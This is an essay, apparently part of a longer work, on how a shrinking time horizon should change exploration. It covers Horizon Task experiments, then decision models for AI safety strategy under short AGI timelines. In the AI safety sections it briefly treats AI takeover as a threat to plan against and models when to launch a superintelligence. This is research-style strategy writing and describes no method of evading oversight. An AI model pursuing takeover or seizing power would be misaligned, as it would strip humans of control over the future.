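In a study co-authored by Robert Wilson and described by the news site PsyPost, young adults used directed exploration more than teenagers did. One might expect the opposite, since younger people usually have more time left to use what they learn. Teenagers seemed more comfortable with uncertainty overall. A liking for the unknown can look like exploration, but someone who likes it equally in every situation isn't adjusting to how useful the information will be. It is unclear whether younger children respond to the horizon.

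Socioemotional selectivity theory holds that people with less time left to live, such as older adults, turn from uncertain future benefits to immediate and certain emotional ones. Phelps and colleagues compared 157 adults with an average age of 69 and 141 with an average age of 21. Each participant played 144 games of the Horizon Task.

Younger and older adults both raised their information bonus when they had six free choices instead of one, and the increase was about equally clear in each group. But the older adults' bonus was lower at both horizons and further from the optimum. It was below 0 in the one-choice games, so they tended to avoid the less-known machine even though its uncertainty should have made no difference. Random exploration also increased in both groups, but by less in the older one.

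These results don't show that older people explore less because their lives are nearer the end. A game gives everyone the same number of choices, and a point from the machine is no more useful to someone with an extra year to live. A habit of caution acquired over years could affect how people play, but so could differences in memory or speed. The older group had also spent about three more years in education. The study compared different people at one point in time, so it can't separate ageing from differences between generations.

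The response times do suggest a specific cause, the older adults' evidence threshold, which was higher than the younger adults' and, unlike theirs, didn't fall in the long games. Phelps and colleagues calculated that with the younger adults' threshold, the older adults' decisions would have been 18.5% noisier with one choice left and 29.4% noisier with six.

Older adults' extra caution did not hurt their performance in this task. They chose the better machine 76.3% of the time, about the same as younger adults (75.1%). In the long games, older adults did better on the first two free choices and the groups did equally well after that, so the younger adults' more random early choices gave them no visible advantage later.

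Neuroscientists adapted the Horizon Task for six rats, which had to travel to the options and had 1, 6 or 15 free choices. The rats explored less when more choices remained, while people on a similar task explored more, as in the other studies.

The rats had to infer from experience how many choices they had left. If they had simply failed to do so, they would have explored equally at all horizons. Their exploration instead differed in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction, so they must have been reacting to something that varied with the length of the game. The study used only six rats and one type of task, so its result is a reason for caution about other species but doesn't count against the findings in humans. In their review, *Balancing exploration and exploitation with information and randomization*, Wilson, Bonawitz and colleagues conclude that many organisms use both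 directed and random exploration, but an animal can use both without adjusting either to the horizon as the theory prescribes.

### Few choices left, or little time for each

A person can be short of time because they have few choices left or because they must make each choice quickly. These often happen together, as when someone has a week to finish a project and an hour for each decision in it, but they affect optimal exploration quite differently.

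A time limit on each decision affects the chooser's ability to work out that a trial is worthwhile. The trial is just as worthwhile with a second to think about each round as with an hour, because the chooser can use the finding equally often.

People nevertheless explore less when they have to hurry. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* cites this finding from bandit experiments as a sign that exploring is mentally demanding. Comparing an uncertain option with a familiar one involves thinking several rounds ahead, while taking the option with the best record does not.

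Time pressure can't explain the horizon effect in Wang and Wilson's experiment, because players had no time limit in either type of game. People also took only about 0.7 seconds on average to make their first free choice in Feng and colleagues' study of the Horizon Task, and younger adults were slightly faster in the long games, where they explored more.

Hurrying may also affect the two kinds of exploration differently. In the drift-diffusion model, someone who settles for less evidence makes noisier choices, so a time limit could increase random exploration while reducing directed exploration. People under time pressure might then choose the worse-looking option more often but the less-known option less often, so whether an experiment showed more or less exploration could depend on which of these it measured.

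People are right to stop trying new things when they have only one choice left. But someone who stops because they have only ten seconds for each of the next hundred choices is probably losing a lot of reward, and could avoid much of that loss by deciding beforehand to try every option a set number of times.

### From nine-second games to real deadlines

The experiments support the fairly narrow claim that people who know several choices remain explore more than people who know only one remains, when they are choosing for points and see the results immediately. This holds in several student samples, in older adults and in a large online sample.

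The experiments don't show that people explore the optimal amount. Phelps and colleagues note that younger adults in earlier studies often had a higher information bonus than is optimal, and all groups had decision noise, which the optimal strategy doesn't have. Players of the restaurant game also adjusted in the right direction but didn't follow the optimal rule.

Longer horizons are mostly untested. Comparing one choice with six covers the range where theory predicts the steepest change. Lattimore's figures showed that with thousands of choices left, even halving the horizon should barely alter exploration. The measured effect of one choice against six varied so much between student samples that an experiment would need a great many people to detect such a small difference.

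It is also unclear whether people who explore a lot in one setting do so in others. Sadeghiyeh and colleagues cite a comparison of foraging, repeated choice and searching through a sequence of options, which found no common factor behind people's exploration across all three types of task. Results from slot machines may therefore not apply even to other laboratory games.

Deadlines months or years away differ from these games in several ways that the earlier sections found important. A scientist with two years left on a grant may get only three or four more results. She doesn't know exactly how long she will have, because the grant may be renewed. Colleagues may publish the answer before she finds it. Discounting, which is negligible over nine seconds, can matter over two years. She also can't repeat the task 150 times to get used to it.

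The closest field evidence concerns when job seekers accept an offer as their benefits run out, not how much they explore. A similar test of exploration would compare people with the same experience whose contracts end on different dates, and record how often each tries a method they haven't used before.

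## Does a nearer AI deadline call for less exploration in safety strategy?

People who work on AI safety, which aims to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophes, face the scientist's problem on a larger scale. They can do technical research on making AI systems behave as intended, work on policy inside governments and AI companies, or train more researchers. Nobody knows which will help most, and there may not be much time to find out.

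In this setting, exploration means comparing strategies, or trying a new research agenda partly to learn how promising it is. Exploitation means pursuing the strategy that currently looks best. The horizon is the time left in which a better strategy could still make a difference. People usually estimate it from AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI systems will reach a specified high level of capability.

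Suppose a safety organisation has ten researchers working on its best current strategy. Two of them could spend a year comparing it with the alternatives, with a 20% chance of finding a strategy that makes everyone's work 50% more valuable. The comparison takes two researcher-years away from direct work. In each later year it adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1 researcher-year of value on average, so it is worthwhile if more than two years remain after it ends. The expected net gain is three researcher-years if five years remain, but the organisation can expect to lose one researcher-year if only one year remains.

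### The 1/e rule and a 15-year timeline

Some people have used the secretary problem to decide how long to explore. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* gives career advice on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A LessWrong commenter who put the median date for a lethally capable AGI 15 years away thought this justified "5-6 years exploring by the standard 1/e algorithm" (15/e is about 5.5).

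The commenter noticed that the answer depends on when the exploring began. If the search includes earlier work in software engineering, four years of a 19-year search have passed, and the rule leaves three more years to explore. If it also includes a computer science degree, eight of 23 years have passed, which leaves about six months.

The rule also makes several assumptions that don't fit a career in AI safety:

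- **The end date is known.** Fifteen years was the commenter's median, so AGI is as likely to arrive before then as after. With a constant hazard rate and that median, there is a 22% chance that it arrives within 5.5 years, before the person has committed to anything.
- **Only the best option counts.** The second-best of ten research agendas could still be very useful. When quality counts, the best looking phase is much shorter than 37%.
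- **Rejected options are lost.** A researcher who leaves one agenda to try another can usually go back.
- **The payoff doesn't depend on when the search ends.** An employer who wants the best secretary does equally well if she hires early or late. A researcher who settles on a good agenda early has more years to work on it.

Feynman's restaurant problem fits the choice of a research agenda better than the secretary problem does, because the visitor can return to an earlier choice and every night adds to the total payoff. Suppose it takes a year to learn how good an agenda is, its quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and exactly 15 years remain. Under the optimal rule, the researcher tries about four agendas on average and has a 21% chance of stopping after the first. With five years left, the average falls to 2.3. The researcher stops once an agenda is good enough, whereas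 under the 1/e rule they would reject even an excellent first agenda and keep looking for five more years.

### The argument for exploring less

The result from bandit problems carries over to safety strategy if five claims are true:

1. After some date, safety work will no longer make a difference, and that date is getting nearer.
2. What people learn by exploring is useful only before that date.
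3. Exploring takes people and time away from direct work.
4. Trials give usable results before the date.
5. The benefits of safety work add up over time, so each year spent on a worse strategy is a loss.

If all five claims are true, the organisation in the example should drop its comparison once it expects to have less than two years left afterwards. There are objections to each claim, though some of them don't strengthen the case for exploring.

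### How near is the date?

The latest AI forecasts are more than twenty years apart. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that AI development at Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI models were doing some of the work. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

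Other forecasters made their estimates before METR's report and forecast different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting geopolitical events. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, forecast "transformative" AI, which could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and would double the rate of scientific and technological progress. The forecasting site Metaculus combines the predictions of well over a thousand people on each of its two main questions about general AI.

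| Source | Made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First weakly general AI | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI | Median October 2032 |
| Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2047 |
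| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 |

There are reasons to doubt both ends of the table. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while experts had underestimated it less. This is a reason to expect AGI sooner than the last two rows suggest.

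Outsiders can't check the main evidence for a 2027 deadline. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important data from their report as proprietary. METR's estimate of the speed-up was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI does much worse on real work than on benchmarks. He cites OpenAI figures in which the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario had projected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the AI Futures Project's change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*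 reviewed forecasts by five types of expert and found none of them especially reliable.

Forecasts have moved later as well as earlier, so the forecast date doesn't necessarily get nearer as time passes. In late 2024, the median answer to Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was December 2026, two years away. By June 2026, the median was June 2028, still two years away. The median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) went from April 2030 in early 2025 to June 2033 that October, so the time left grew from about five years to more than seven. By July 2026, about six years were left. Someone who used these medians as their horizon would have had no less reason to explore in mid-2026 than a year and a half earlier, as would also be true under a constant hazard rate.

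The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. The jump to 2027 came less than three months later. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of the speed-up they inferred from METR's report below 4%. A planner who relied on these forecasts should have cut back on exploration in November, but could not have known in August that this would be necessary.

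Even a planner who thinks 2027 is the most likely year may have a long horizon on average. Suppose the organisation in the example sees a 50% chance that its work stops mattering as soon as the comparison ends and a 50% chance that it has ten more years. It expects five years on average, so the comparison gains three researcher-years in expectation, despite a 50% chance of gaining nothing. Kokotajlo's forecast before the November update had a similarly long tail. Ord read it as a 28% chance of AI at the level of top human experts during the current presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later still.

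Safety work still matters after an AI system reaches a milestone. Mowshowitz distinguishes this milestone from the point of no return, after which human decisions can't change the outcome. That point could come soon after the milestone if AI systems quickly build much better ones, or years later if progress is slower. Some safety work may be most useful in between, when researchers can study very capable systems that are still under control.

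Finally, a safety organisation can try to delay the deadline, whereas a gambler can't add rounds to the game. The November forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, and Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In late November, OpenAI proposed a way for companies to measure the pace of AI development, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. If two researchers working for a year had a 10% chance of causing a five-year delay, they would add half a year on average. For an organisation of ten, that is worth five researcher-years, more than the two it spends. Extra time also makes every other trial more worthwhile.

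### Who can still use a finding?

If the date is the point of no return, findings are useful only before it, almost by definition. But the number of people who use a finding before then can vary greatly. An organisation that publishes its comparison may influence researchers elsewhere who join the field years later.

If fifty researchers would switch to the better strategy instead of ten, the comparison adds five researcher-years of value a year and makes up for the research time spent on it in under five months. Exploration may therefore be worthwhile for the whole field even when the deadline is too close for one organisation to benefit from it. But other researchers would have to accept the result, and one organisation's judgement about strategy may not persuade many of them.

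AI systems might also use the findings. If AI makes researchers much more productive, they could do more research in the last year before the deadline than in several earlier years combined. Suppose the organisation has only one year left after the comparison, but AI tools make each researcher four times as productive that year. The better strategy then adds an expected four researcher-years of value at today's pace, twice what the organisation gave up to make the comparison. The horizon in this case is the amount of work still to come, which can grow even as the number of years left shrinks.

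Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) predicts that if AI systems take over all AI research by the end of 2027, progress will be rapid from then on and there will be little time to use AI labour while people can still control it. A later, slower transition would leave more time for this. The extra productivity from AI labour is therefore least certain when the deadline is nearest.

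### What does exploring cost?

In a bandit problem, choosing one option means giving up the others for that round. The safety field, however, can have some people test new agendas while others pursue established ones, so it never has to stop all its direct work to explore. Exploration still takes some people away from direct work.

The value lost by exploring also depends on who explores. Forethought expects that on short timelines the field will lack experienced people more than money. The few people who can compare strategies well could probably also do some of the best direct work, so more is lost when they explore. Someone who is still learning gives up much less by trying several agendas, because their direct work would be less valuable, and they may gain skills from the trials.

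AI labour could make exploration cheaper. Forethought notes that if an AI system can do a job, an organisation can run as many copies as it can pay for, without recruiting or training them. AI forecasters already match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Hiring a team of expert forecasters to study a question used to take weeks and cost thousands of dollars.

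But AI speeds up direct work too, which makes each hour away from it more costly. In the example, suppose AI makes direct work d times as fast and the comparison e times as fast:

- The comparison takes 1/e years, during which the two researchers would have produced 2d/e researcher-years of work at today's pace.
- Each later year, the comparison adds d researcher-years on average.
- It therefore needs (2d/e) ÷ d = 2/e years to pay for itself.

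Faster direct work doesn't change whether comparing strategies is worthwhile, because it increases the work lost during the comparison and the gains afterwards in the same proportion. If AI makes direct work ten times as fast but doesn't help with the comparison, the organisation still needs more than two years afterwards for the comparison to be worthwhile. If AI makes the comparison four times as fast, it needs only six months. AI labour is therefore a reason to explore more only if it helps people work out which strategy is better, and not just carry out the one they have.

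So far, the evidence of a large speed-up is about building more capable AI systems. METR's estimate for Anthropic used scores on well-specified tests, so it provides little evidence about research with no agreed measure of success. Mowshowitz reports that many people see "research taste", or judgement about which ideas to pursue, as the main thing AI systems still lack. Choosing a safety strategy relies heavily on such judgement, so e may be well below d for now.

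### Slow answers and new options

Several strategies people might explore take years to show results. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to write, publish and have a real impact. Founding a research field can take longer. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now employs hundreds of people. A one-year trial of building that field might have looked like a failure.

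If feedback is slow, trials may not give results in time, but that doesn't strengthen the case for exploring. In the example, if the comparison's results took two more years to arrive, the organisation would need more than four years after the comparison, instead of more than two, for exploring to be worthwhile. Exploration would therefore become pointless sooner as the deadline approached. If no trial could give a usable answer before the deadline, exploring now would already have no value, and a nearer deadline could not reduce its value further.

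AI forecasters might shorten the wait by predicting a strategy's results before anyone tries it. They would need to make conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an AI catastrophe if a particular law passes. In a test by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that researchers expect gradual improvement and are working on a better test.

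An accurate conditional forecast can also mislead. Suppose governments pass strict AI laws mainly after alarming accidents. Catastrophe might then be more likely in worlds with strict laws, even if the laws reduce the risk. Someone choosing a strategy needs to know what the laws would cause.

Findings can also go out of date. Ord points out that today's large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote, and he thinks another nine years could bring different leading companies and technology. If any finding about strategy is useful for at most four years, the organisation with an even chance of having no time or ten years left after the comparison expects only two useful years. It then breaks even instead of gaining three researcher-years.

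New technology can also create new options, such as paying AI systems to do safety research. Nobody can test a strategy before it exists, so some exploration may make sense even close to the deadline. But it should be quick and focus on strategies people could adopt immediately. If a new strategy might do harm, that is another reason to study it first.

### One outcome or a running total?

In the standard bandit problem, every payoff adds to the total. Avoiding an AI catastrophe looks more like a single outcome. If a disaster happens, years of excellent work on the wrong strategy may have achieved nothing.

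If only the final outcome matters, exploring might not reduce the payoff at first, as with the cosmetics company that tests creams before launching one. But a safety strategy needs time to take effect. Suppose preventing a catastrophe depends on having one good safeguard in place by the deadline, and any safeguard takes two years to build. With five years left, the field can spend three years comparing designs and still finish in time. With three years left, it can spend one. With two years left, it should start building the most promising design immediately. A nearer deadline still reduces exploration, but here each year lost removes a full year of it, until none is left.

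Even when an outcome is all-or-nothing, changes in its probability can add up. Forethought measures the impact of work against AI takeover as the reduction in the probability of a takeover multiplied by the value of the future without one. By this measure, two projects that each cut the risk by one percentage point are together worth twice as much as one. The standard model is then a reasonable approximation, and years spent on a weaker strategy are a loss.

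If the field's current strategies would almost certainly fall short of what is needed, small contributions to them would add little, and someone may reasonably prefer a long shot that could be enough. As in the target problems discussed earlier, they would be taking the risk for its payoff, not for what they could learn, although switching near the deadline can look like exploration.

### Which timelines to plan for

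People who agree that the AI deadline is uncertain still disagree about which dates to prepare for. The choice affects exploration, because someone who plans only for 2027 has almost no reason to explore, while someone who plans for 2045 has plenty.

Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* summarises two arguments from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for giving short timelines extra weight. If AI arrives soon, fewer people will have time to work on the problem, so each person's contribution counts for more. The work is also easier to target, because people already know which companies, countries and techniques are likely to be involved.

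Delaney's *What timelines to act on* collects further arguments on both sides. One depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive early or late, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% if it arrives early and 5% if it arrives late. Early arrival then accounts for 80% of the total risk, which seems to favour preparing for it. But if the chance of avoiding catastrophe is only 5% with early arrival and 45% with late arrival, late arrival accounts for 90% of the total chance of a good outcome, which seems to favour preparing for that instead.

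Both calculations leave out how much a person's work could change the result. A scenario with many catastrophes deserves more effort only if someone can prevent some of them, and a scenario with many good outcomes may not need more help.

Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future afterwards would be better. Two people separately made rough estimates that a future without a takeover would be 29% and 54% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027. They thought 2027 would be worse partly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Both also thought 2045 would be worse than 2035, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then.

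Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline. For someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the equivalent cut on the 2027 timeline would be 2.6 to 3.1 points. The estimates are fragile, and the people who made them said they might have ranked the dates differently on another day.

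Forethought concludes that the best timeline to plan for depends on what a person can contribute. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should mostly focus on short timelines, and funders on dates closer to 2035, because finding good uses for large sums takes time. People trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing an AI takeover should look further ahead, perhaps to 2045. If this is right, a shorter forecast should change some people's plans much more than others'.

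Ord argues that the field should spread its work across many possible arrival dates for transformative AI. He gives about a one in five chance that it will arrive within five years, so he thinks a book that needs five years to have an impact keeps about 80% of the expected value it would have without the deadline. This argument depends heavily on the forecast. If the chance were 60%, the book would lose 60% of its expected value, and a shorter project could easily be better. Wiblin, who interviewed Ord in August 2026, reports that Ord accepts that work on short timelines has special advantages, including being more concrete and more neglected.

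Mowshowitz considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes that the crucial events will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. This standard is hard to meet because few strategies work equally well on every timeline, but an organisation could meet it by running several projects, each suited to a different date.

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* recommends that individuals write down how likely AGI is to arrive in, say, 2027, 2032 and 2042, make the best plan for each date, and estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk from AI. They then multiply each plan's risk reduction by the probability of its date and choose the plan with the highest result. The post suggests that people who dislike the risk of having no impact could blend the plans.

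The procedure undervalues exploration. Someone who plans as if AGI will arrive in 2032 has no reason to find out when it will arrive, or whether they would be good at the work planned for other dates. Blending plans helps only if the person includes some steps to gain information.

Delaney's last argument for prioritizing short timelines is that switching from a short-timeline plan to a long one is easier than the reverse. Someone who prepares for 2027 and sees no AGI still has time to make a new plan, but someone who spends five years preparing for 2040 can't get those years back if AGI arrives in 2028. In the earlier example with an unknown hazard rate, the best plan was likewise to wait before exploring.

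This works only if a long-term project loses little by starting late. Delaney himself notes that people can't rush community building at the end. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which overlaps with AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. If a new field grew at that rate, starting it three years late would leave it 25–49% smaller at every later date. Short-timeline work could still be the better choice for those three years despite this loss.

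Some investments keep more options open than others. Multiplier compares a master's degree with research aimed at a distant date. The degree is of little use if AI arrives before the student finishes, but it is useful on most later timelines. The research depends on guesses about a world that may look very different, so it could be wasted even if the long timeline is right. A person can therefore prepare for a late date without committing to one guess about what the world will be like then.

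Delaney suggests that people should specialise in different timelines even if they agree on the probabilities. People already working at leading AI companies or in key government jobs should focus on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. The same reasoning applies to exploration. An employee who can change an AI company's safety practices this year gives up a lot by spending the year comparing agendas. A student who could do little before 2028 can try several agendas and lose almost nothing, and what they learn is most useful in scenarios where they still have time to apply it.

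## Models of when to stop studying and act

In the safety organisation's example, every strategy did at least some good, but some actions meant to reduce the risk from AI could increase it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists fourteen ways a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For instance, development might move to less scrupulous companies or less cooperative countries, or people might conclude that an early pause was pointless and refuse a later one that mattered more.

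An organisation considering such a campaign is uncertain whether it would do more good than harm, which is called sign uncertainty. The organisation could study the question before acting, but studying takes time that it could spend campaigning.

### Study first or act now

Suppose the campaign does 1 unit of good a year with probability p, and h units of harm a year otherwise. There are n years left. A study lasting k years would show which case is true, but the organisation can't campaign until the study ends. Once a campaign has started, nobody can call it off. The expected totals are:

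- acting now: n × (p − (1 − p)h)
- studying first, then campaigning only if that does good: (n − k) × p

Studying first gives up k years of good if the campaign is beneficial, and avoids n years of harm if it isn't. If acting now looks worthwhile, the study is better when

n/k > p / ((1 − p)h)

The right-hand side is the expected good divided by the expected harm. The organisation should therefore study first if the time left divided by the study's length exceeds this ratio.

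| Chance that the campaign does good | Harm a year if it doesn't | Expected gain a year from acting now | Study first if the time left is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.5 times the study's length |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 9 times |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.6 | 3 times |

For a one-year study with p = 0.9 and h = 1, studying first yields 8.1 units with ten years left, and acting now yields 8.0. With five years left, studying first yields 3.6 and acting now yields 4.0, so the shorter horizon favors acting now, as in a bandit problem.

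If the end date is uncertain and the hazard rate is constant, the study is worthwhile only if the expected time left is more than 0.9, 8.5 and 2.5 times the study's length in the three cases. These thresholds are lower than those for a known end date because the process may last much longer than expected, which would make the study especially useful.

### When acting now looks harmful

The condition above applies only if the campaign looks beneficial on present evidence. Suppose instead that p = 0.4 and h = 1, so acting now has an expected loss of 0.2 a year. The organisation must then choose between studying and doing nothing. If the study uses nothing but time, it is worthwhile as long as any time remains after it ends.

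If a one-year study also uses staff time worth 0.5 units, its expected net gain with n years left is 0.4 × (n − 1) − 0.5, which is positive only when n is greater than 2.25. With two years left, the organisation should run neither the study nor the campaign. A shorter horizon never makes the campaign worth running without a study, because it shortens the period of expected harm without turning the harm into a benefit.

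A lack of time to test a plan is a reason to go ahead with it only if the plan already looks better than doing nothing. At p = 0.5 and h = 1, acting on a guess has an expected value of zero whether one year or fifty years are left.

### A study that can be wrong

A study of whether a campaign helps or harms will seldom settle the question. Suppose it gives the right answer 80% of the time, with p = 0.6 and h = 1. Of 100 such campaigns, 60 do good and 40 do harm, and the study approves 48 of the good ones and 8 of the harmful ones. An organisation that follows its results gains an average of 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.40 units in each year after the study, compared with 0.60 if the study were always right. The study is then worth doing only if the time left is more than twice the study's length, instead of 1.5 times.

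With p = 0.9 and h = 1, the same study is worthless however long the horizon, because no result would change the choice. Of 100 campaigns, 90 do good and 10 do harm, and the study gives bad results for 18 of the good ones and 8 of the harmful ones. Even after a bad result, the campaign is about 69% likely to do good, so the organisation should go ahead.

| Chance of good, and harm | Study always right | Right 95% of the time | Right 80% of the time |
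|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, harm of 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.9, harm of 1 | 9 | 17 | Never worthwhile |
| 0.9, harm of 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 11 |

The time left must exceed the study's length multiplied by the figure shown. When the possible harm equals the possible good, a study can change the decision only if it is more reliable than the organisation's existing belief. An organisation that is already 90% confident needs a study that is right more than 90% of the time. If the harm would be three times as large as the good, a study that is right more than 75% of the time is enough, because a modest chance of harm is then reason to stop.

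### Harm that happens once, and actions that can stop

In the model, harm builds up every year and nobody can call off the campaign. If either assumption changes, the decision can stop depending on the horizon.

If the organisation can campaign while the study runs and stop as soon as it gets bad news, it should start at once whenever the campaign looks beneficial. Compared with studying first, it gains p − (1 − p)h in each year of the study, and the sign of that number doesn't depend on how many years follow. Waiting for evidence makes sense mainly when an action is hard to reverse, or when the same people would have to both study and campaign.

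Some harms are a one-off loss of fixed size D, no matter when someone acts. Acting now is then worth np − (1 − p)D and studying first is worth (n − k)p. Studying first is better when (1 − p)D is greater than kp, which doesn't depend on n. With p = 0.9 and a one-year study, the organisation should wait if the loss is larger than nine years' worth of good, whether the deadline is ten years away or a hundred. Extra years add the same amount to both plans, because studying first loses one year of benefit either way.

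A nearer deadline justifies skipping the study only if it also reduces the possible harm. If a mistake would cause the same loss whether the deadline is next month or in ten years, a nearer deadline reduces the benefit of acting but not the loss.

### Crucial considerations

The model treats the sign as one fact that one study can reveal, but several "crucial considerations" can affect the same plan. Bostrom uses this term for an idea or argument that would change the direction of someone's efforts, not just the details.

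Bostrom raises three points about pausing AI development. A pause gives safety researchers more time. But chips and algorithms may keep improving during it, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. A pause may also be much more useful late in development, when researchers have the dangerous system in front of them. Someone who considered only the first two points would oppose a late pause that might be worthwhile.

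Suppose each consideration that the organisation hasn't yet examined has a 20% chance of reversing the sign, independently of the others. The chance that its present view is correct is then:

| Considerations not yet examined | Chance that the present view is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 50.3% |

A study that settles all but one consideration is therefore 80% accurate. With ten unexamined considerations, settling five raises the organisation's confidence only from 50.3% in one direction to 54% in one direction or the other. Most of the value comes from settling the last few considerations, so an inquiry cut short by a deadline may achieve very little.

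Suppose there are three unexamined considerations and each takes a year to examine. With three years left, the best plan is to campaign at once, which is worth 0.65 units, against 0.60 for examining one consideration first. With four years left, the best plan is to examine one, campaign if it doesn't reverse the sign, and otherwise keep studying. This is worth 0.94 units, against 0.86 for campaigning at once. So it can be best to complete only part of an inquiry before a deadline, deciding after each finding whether to continue.

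### What if nobody can give the probabilities?

It is hard to say where a figure such as 0.6 would come from, because no one has observed many pauses in AI development and counted how often they helped. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute, discusses objections of this kind under headings including arbitrariness, imprecision and ambiguity aversion. It also has a section on "conscious unawareness", or knowing that there are possibilities one hasn't thought of.

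The worry is that the choice of probability is arbitrary, since someone could just as well have said 0.45 as 0.6, and the two figures lead to opposite decisions. A natural response is to use a range of probabilities. If p could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9 and h is 1, the minimum time left that justifies studying first varies from one to nine times the study's length. An organisation with twelve times the study's length remaining should therefore study first whichever value is right. If it has only three times the study's length, the answer depends on p, so the range doesn't settle the decision.

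A long horizon therefore makes the decision less sensitive to an arbitrary guess:

| Time left, as a multiple of the study's length | Study first if the chance of doing good is below |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 20 | 95% |

This table assumes h = 1 and a study that is always right. As the deadline approaches, more of the disagreement about p matters, and there is less time to resolve it.

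Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown odds. One version judges each plan by the least favourable probability in the range. If p is between 0.5 and 0.9, the worst-case expected value is zero for acting now and 0.5 × (n − k) for studying first. An ambiguity-averse organisation should therefore study first as long as any time remains afterwards, even when someone sure that p is 0.9 would act.

None of this helps if the range spans the break-even point and there is no time for a study. An organisation that thinks p is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6 can't tell whether a campaign has positive expected value, and the model gives it no reason to act or to refrain. Conscious unawareness makes this worse, because the organisation can't design a study of considerations it hasn't thought of. Supporters of more research can reply that people discover such considerations through research, but it is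 hard to estimate how many they would find before a given date.

### Waiting to launch a superintelligence

Launching a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, could cause one-off harm, since a bad launch could kill everyone. A good launch could protect people from other dangers, but waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk.

Bostrom cites a minimal model of this choice that Binder published in 2021. A failed launch causes extinction, and the risk of failure, P, falls at a proportional rate r as safety work advances. Humanity also faces a constant yearly chance δ of extinction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, which a successful launch removes permanently. The aim is to maximise the chance that humanity ends up safe.

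Waiting a little longer removes rP from the launch risk. It also exposes humanity to the background danger, which costs δ × (1 − P), because only a launch that would have succeeded is worth losing. The two balance at

P = δ / (δ + r)

Waiting is better while the launch risk is above this level, and humanity should launch once the risk falls to it. If the background danger is 0.1% a year and safety work reduces the launch risk by 10% a year, the level is about 0.9%.

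The horizon here is the time humanity can expect to survive without the launch, 1/δ, which is 1,000 years in this example. Because the hazard rate is constant, this horizon never gets shorter, and waiting ends only because safety work has less risk left to remove. As long as δ never falls towards zero, launching eventually is better than never launching, however dangerous the system is, because never launching leads to extinction sooner or later.

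In this model, the risk falls on a schedule known from the start, so humanity learns nothing by waiting. The model therefore describes preparation rather than exploration. A one-off improvement in safety brings the launch date forward but doesn't lower the risk at launch. If researchers suddenly halved the present risk, humanity should launch 6.6 years earlier, at the same 0.9% risk as before. The model also leaves out how good the future would be after a successful launch, and outcomes between complete success and extinction.

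### Bostrom's model for people alive today

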